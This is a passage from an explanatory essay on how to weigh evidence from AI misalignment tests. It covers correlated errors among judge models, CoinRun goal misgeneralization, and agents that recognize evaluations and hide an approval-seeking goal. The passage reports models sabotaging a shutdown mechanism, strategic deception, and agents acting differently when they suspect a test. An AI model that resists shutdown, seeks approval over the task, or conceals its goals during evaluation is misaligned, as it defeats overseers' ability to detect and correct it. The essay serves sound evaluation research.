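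If these findings carry over to the battery, a judge that resembles the agent might rate its approval-seeking as acceptable, and so would tend to miss H on all three tests. Three positives would then be stronger evidence for H, and three negatives would be weaker evidence against it. A judge that flags approval-seeking too readily would have the opposite effect. Most research on judges concerns the quality of answers, not the motives behind behavior, so it gives little indication of which error is more likely.

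### Why nine judges can be worth only two

One remedy is to have several judges vote on each result, which helps more if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

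Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but so did models that were individually more accurate, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. Many of the models in both studies are outdated, but this trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

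Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of judges is

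k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent judges. With this correlation, a panel of 100 would be worth only 2.5, and no panel could be worth more than about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators scored 5.8.

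The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8 percent. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

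Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and a model that sides with a large minority may have a reasonable interpretation. But question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall. The panel was also worth only about two judges when the task was to pick the better of two answers, which is closer to what a judge usually does.

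All of these studies test whether different judges make the same mistake about the same answer. The battery as described has a more basic problem, because a single judge may make the same kind of mistake on all three tests. Giving each test its own judge would help to the extent that the judges' biases differ. If they all mistake politeness for approval-seeking, the three scores will still share that error.

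Using different kinds of evaluator would be better. A simple program can record which option the agent chose in the forced-choice scenario, so that test doesn't need a judge. In the coding task, automatic checks can show whether the agent's changes made the program worse, although someone still has to decide why the agent made them. People could score the interview.

Kim and colleagues advise checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it evaluates. For approval-seeking, the closest equivalent would be to have the judge score agents deliberately trained to seek approval and equally polite agents that put the task first. If it marked many of the second group as approval-seekers, its three positive scores for the software agent should count for much less.

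## The four accounts applied to one test battery

Suppose the software agent tests positive in the forced-choice scenario, the interview and the coding task. The way the three results are connected mostly determines how much they should raise the researchers' confidence in H, the hypothesis that the agent seeks approval even at the expense of the task.

Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.2, and each test is positive with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. One positive has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability of H to 0.53. If the tests' errors are unconnected, three positives have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5³, or about 91, and raise the probability of H to 0.96.

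Now suppose that if H is false, there is a 15 percent chance that the judge has a fault that makes it mark every test positive. It might mistake politeness for approval-seeking, for example. Without the fault, each test gives a false positive 5.9 percent of the time, so each test's overall rate is still 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 = 0.20. But the probability of three false positives is now

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ = 0.150,

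instead of 0.2³ = 0.008. The likelihood ratio of three positives falls to 0.729/0.150 = 4.9, and the probability of H reaches only 0.55.

| Number of positives | H, if errors are unconnected | H, with the possible judge fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.37 |

If the judge may be faulty, every positive after the second counts slightly against H, because a faulty judge always gives a positive, while a real approval-seeker tests positive only 90 percent of the time. If the fault is just as likely to be present when H is true, and each test still detects H 90 percent of the time, the probability of H after three positives is again 0.55.

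### Do different tasks make different methods?

The three tasks are very different, but they share the same agent, interface and judge. Stegenga and Menon's definition of ontic independence does not specify whether the differences or the shared parts matter more, so a tester could defend either the verdict that the tests are independent or the verdict that they are not, as with the 1944 work on DNA.

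The tests can reasonably share an agent, since the agent is what the researchers want to learn about. Six analyses of one extract would have been fine if everyone had known that it contained only DNA. But an agent, like the extract, may contain other things that produce the same results, such as a habit it picked up from its training text. The shared judge is easier to criticize, because the researchers' question doesn't require using the same judge for every test.

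Psychologists mix tasks for their own reason, which is to establish that a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models and distinguishes several kinds of evidence for it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of what it measures, and convergent validity if its results correlate with those of tests for similar things.

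*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends measuring a trait such as personality with a battery of behavioral scenarios, self-descriptions and forced choices, which is close to the three tests here. But it mixes methods for coverage, and methods chosen for coverage can still share a source of bias. A course may use an essay, an interview and practical work to cover every skill, for example, while one biased examiner grades all three.

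### What CPI requires the tester to know

The battery clearly fails Stegenga and Menon's own condition (CPI). If H is false, three positives are almost 19 times as probable as they would be if the results were independent. This verdict is right, and the chance of three false positives is also the right thing to want to know, because anyone who knew both that and how often an approval-seeker tests positive three times could calculate the probability of H directly.

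However, the 15 percent was invented for the example, and the answer changes a great deal with it.

| Chance of the judge fault if H is false | Chance of three false positives | H after three positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 5.4% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 0.64 |
| 15% | 15.0% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0.48 |

Each test has the same error rates in every row, so the researchers could measure those rates perfectly and still not know which row describes their battery. To be 90 percent confident in H, they would need three false positives to occur together no more than about 2 percent of the time. By the rule of three for errors not seen in a sample, showing this would take about 150 agents known not to seek approval, with no triple false positives among them. Those agents would also have to resemble the one under test.

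CPI also doesn't help the researchers repair the battery. If they somehow learned that three false positives occur together 15 percent of the time, they would not know whether to change the judge, the system prompt or the tasks.

### Which faults to look for

Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account is more useful for this. The battery is not independent by their standard either, because the training text, the system prompt and the judge could each cause false positives on several tests at once. But each of these possible faults suggests an experiment.

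Rescoring takes the least work. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same model outputs under several scoring setups and found misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. A judge's agreement with people does not rule out such problems. One deception benchmark had a reported 97.1 percent agreement with humans, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18 percent of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

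Another check is to run the tests where the suspected cause is absent. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are odd but harmless, and a judge still marked 5.88 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned. Some of the misbehavior in the original experiments may therefore come from unusual training of any kind. For the software agent, the equivalent would be to give the three tests to a similar agent that never received ratings from reviewers. If that agent also tested positive on all three, the results would probably be due to something other than a goal learned from those ratings.

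A shared fault can affect a whole body of research as well as one battery. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether they measured the intended property, covered it fully and would generalize to real use. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments and several separate demonstrations, yet they rated it only "weakly plausible". They gave the same rating to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

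Uuk and colleagues stress that the rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on generalizing to real use. If they all depend on artificial settings, that artificiality is a bottleneck, and ten more demonstrations in similar settings would not remove it.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account doesn't include a way for the researchers to tell when their list of faults is complete, or which fault to tackle first. They might replace the judge and then get three more positives because the system prompt includes an instruction to be agreeable. A tester who only tries to make the methods as different as possible may put a lot of effort into differences that don't matter.

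### Which test to run next

On Schupbach's account, the tester should name a rival that explains the results so far and find a test on which H and the rival predict different results. The judge fault is the obvious rival to test, because after three positives it has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for H and less than 0.001 for everything else.

The researchers could set another coding task like the first, but have a program check whether the agent's changes made the software worse. The probability of a positive result on this fourth test might be 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if the judge is at fault. Alternatively, they could set a new type of task and have the old judge score it.

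| Fourth test | Chance of a positive | H after a positive | H after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of task, same judge | 94% | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Similar coding task, scored by a program | 54% | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The researchers would probably learn very little from the new type of task, even though it looks more diverse. A negative result would be valuable because it would show that the judge does not mark everything positive, but there is only a 6 percent chance of getting one. The coding task closely resembles an earlier test, but either result would be strong evidence about whether the judge is to blame.

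The original three tests still have some value on this account. Together they help rule out a habit of always choosing option B, for example, but not a faulty judge.

Naming the rival explanation has already changed how researchers interpret one prominent result. As Gupta and colleagues recount, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation found that much of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Finding the same behavior in more models would not have revealed this, because both explanations predict sabotage.

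*Instrumental Choices* (2026) builds such comparisons into a benchmark that gives agents matched variants of tasks in seven computer environments. The agents' behavior depended on how useful that behavior was for reaching their objective. But according to the paper, the variants do not exhaust the possible causes, and the behavior does not reveal the agents' underlying goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

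A great many results can agree without distinguishing between two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent would have played well whether its goal was to reach the coin or to move right.

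A computer generates CoinRun's levels, so researchers could test the agent on thousands that it has never seen. Success on these levels would show that it had not merely memorized a sequence of moves. But as long as the coin stays in its usual place, "get the coin" and "go right" predict success equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each level. Even if the results were independent given either goal, multiplying these ratios would still give 1, so they would not favor either goal.

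When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This one change distinguished the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end, which no number of ordinary levels could have done.

The way researchers score such a test still matters, because an agent running right often hits the moved coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it wanted the coin.

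An agent trained with a method meant to fix the problem got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. With these last two rates for coin-seekers and right-runners, getting the coin once has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, and reaching a ratio of 100 would take about 80 levels on average. Watching the agent run past a coin within easy reach is much more informative than counting coins.

Moving the coin also left open the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that other objectives could fit the behavior, and they tested this one by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

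The training data can suggest which rival explanations to worry about. The agent confused the coin with the end of the level because the coin had always been there in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

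The company testing the software agent should therefore ask which things always occurred together in its training. If reviewers gave high ratings only to work that followed their suggestions, the agent could have learned to seek approval, or just to avoid contradicting people. The three tests separate approval from the needs of the task, but they do not separate seeking approval from avoiding contradiction.

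A better test would be a task in which a reviewer makes a bad suggestion but will never see the result. An agent that wants approval would then have less reason to follow the suggestion, while an agent that avoids contradicting people would have just as much reason as before.

### An agent that recognizes every test

It is harder to rule out an agent that believes each scenario is a test of obedience and sides with the reviewer for that reason, but would put the task first in ordinary work. This agent would test positive on all three original tests, and also on the fourth, because it actually makes the program worse.

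Suppose that if H is false, there is a 2 percent chance that the agent is like this. Four positive results then raise the probability of H to 0.82 instead of 0.92. If the chance is 5 percent, they raise the probability of H to only 0.72. Adding more tests that the agent recognizes cannot eliminate this rival explanation, no matter who or what scores them.

A tester checking for ontic independence would probably miss the problem, since the tasks and scoring could differ in every visible way. Test recognition violates CPI because it makes false positives occur together, but measuring how often they do would require other agents that are known to lack the goal and that recognize tests in the same way.

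Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account does not easily accommodate test recognition, because the error comes from the agent's response to being tested and will recur with any method the agent recognizes as a test. The problem is worse if an agent that has the goal hides it when tested, because the error then depends on whether H, the hypothesis being tested, is true.

Connected errors can make negative results much weaker evidence against H. If the tests' errors are unconnected, three negatives lower the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.0005. Suppose instead that the 10 percent of approval-seekers who test negative do so because they recognize every test and hide their goal. Three negatives then lower the probability only to about 0.05, almost a hundred times as high.

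Schupbach's account deals with this rival best, provided that someone has thought of the rival. A discriminating test has to vary whether the agent believes it is being tested and keep everything else the same. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly suggest measuring whether a model's behavior changes as it becomes more or less obvious that the model is being evaluated.

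The researchers could prepare two versions of a coding task, one with the usual signs of a test and one disguised as the agent's daily work. An approval-seeker should give in to the reviewer in both, whereas an agent that is only responding to tests should give in mainly in the first. Suppose that a test-responding agent gives in 10 percent of the time when it doesn't recognize a test, and that the probability of the agent being this kind is again 2 percent. A positive result on the disguised task then raises the probability of H from 0.82 to 0.98 if such an agent never recognizes the task as a test, or to 0.92 if it does so half the time.

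So the researchers also need to know whether the disguise worked, and they can't infer that from the agent's silence. *Instrumental Choices* could not rule out that its agents recognized the evaluation without mentioning it. In pilot runs of Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, Claude Opus 4 often suggested that the setting was a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It stopped doing this after the researchers adjusted the hostile letters it could read, and they suspect that direct challenges to its values had made it suspicious. But the model may still have suspected a test without saying so.

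A researcher could also use recognition to dismiss any unwelcome result. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who claim a model recognized an evaluation need independent evidence and should say what would count against the claim. In this case, it would count against recognition if removing the signs of a test didn't change how often the agent gives in.

Using records of the agent's ordinary work avoids the need to disguise a test, but as Smith and colleagues point out, behavior outside a constructed test usually has more possible explanations. If the agent accepts a poor suggestion at work, the reviewer may have known something that isn't in the records.

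### Is there a definite goal to find?

All these calculations assume that H is either true or false. Smith and colleagues explain why that may be too simple for a language model. We usually infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and small changes in context can alter what the model seems to believe.

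Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a mental state to the extent that attributing the state helps us predict what the system does. If two attributions lead to the same predictions, there may be no fact about which is correct.

The definition of a goal affects which shared factors count as errors. Suppose the software agent learned from its training text to side with reviewers, and now does so everywhere. If a goal is a pattern that predicts behavior, the agent arguably has the goal and acquired it from that text. If a goal has to be an internal aim that guides the agent's choices, the text may have produced only a habit, and all three positives may be signs of that habit. The researchers have to decide which definition H uses before they can say whether the training text is a confounder.

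Tagliabue and Dung, who explicitly use agreement between measures to study models' preferences, choose a definition close to the first. They count preferences as stable if what a model says it likes correlates with what it chooses. In their virtual environment, each model could visit four rooms of letters, one of which had letters on topics the model had earlier said it liked.

When it could explore freely, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters in that room and about 2 in each of the others. It still read most there when entry cost ten times as much as entry to the cheapest room. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did only 26 percent of its free reading in its supposedly favorite room, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. The two measures therefore agreed for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 3.7.

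Tagliabue and Dung think such measures are more likely to miss something real than to detect something that isn't there. This is reasonable if a preference is just a stable pattern of choices, but less convincing if a preference has to be more than that, because a model that drifts toward philosophy whatever it is doing would both name philosophy and choose letters about it.

Other researchers limit what they claim. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a benchmark much like the battery, with 76 tasks in six groups, scored by a judge model. The tasks test for reasoning about matters such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. The paper says the scores do not show that a model has a corresponding internal goal or that the behavior would persist in other contexts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* likewise uses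 the term "self-referential response consistency" instead of selfhood for what it measures.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects its behavior has, and why it behaves that way. Three positive results are evidence of the first kind. If the scoring is sound, they support the claim that the agent sides with reviewers in these tests. To support a claim about the agent's goal, researchers would also have to vary the possible causes and rule out other explanations.

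Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more skeptical. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is that goals can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the software agent might want this reviewer's approval, anyone's approval, or a high rating.

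This is a good reason not to read too much detail into a battery's results, but it doesn't make testing pointless. If two descriptions of the goal predict the same behavior wherever the company will use the agent, the company has little practical need to choose between them. If they predict different behavior somewhere that matters, researchers can construct that situation, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin, though they cannot list every possible description in advance.

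The CoinRun agent also shows that an agent may not have a single goal that every method would find. It had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall when it could. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent valued the wall, and someone who watched it play would have concluded that it wanted to go right. Each would have been right about one part of the agent, so their disagreement would not have meant that either method had failed.
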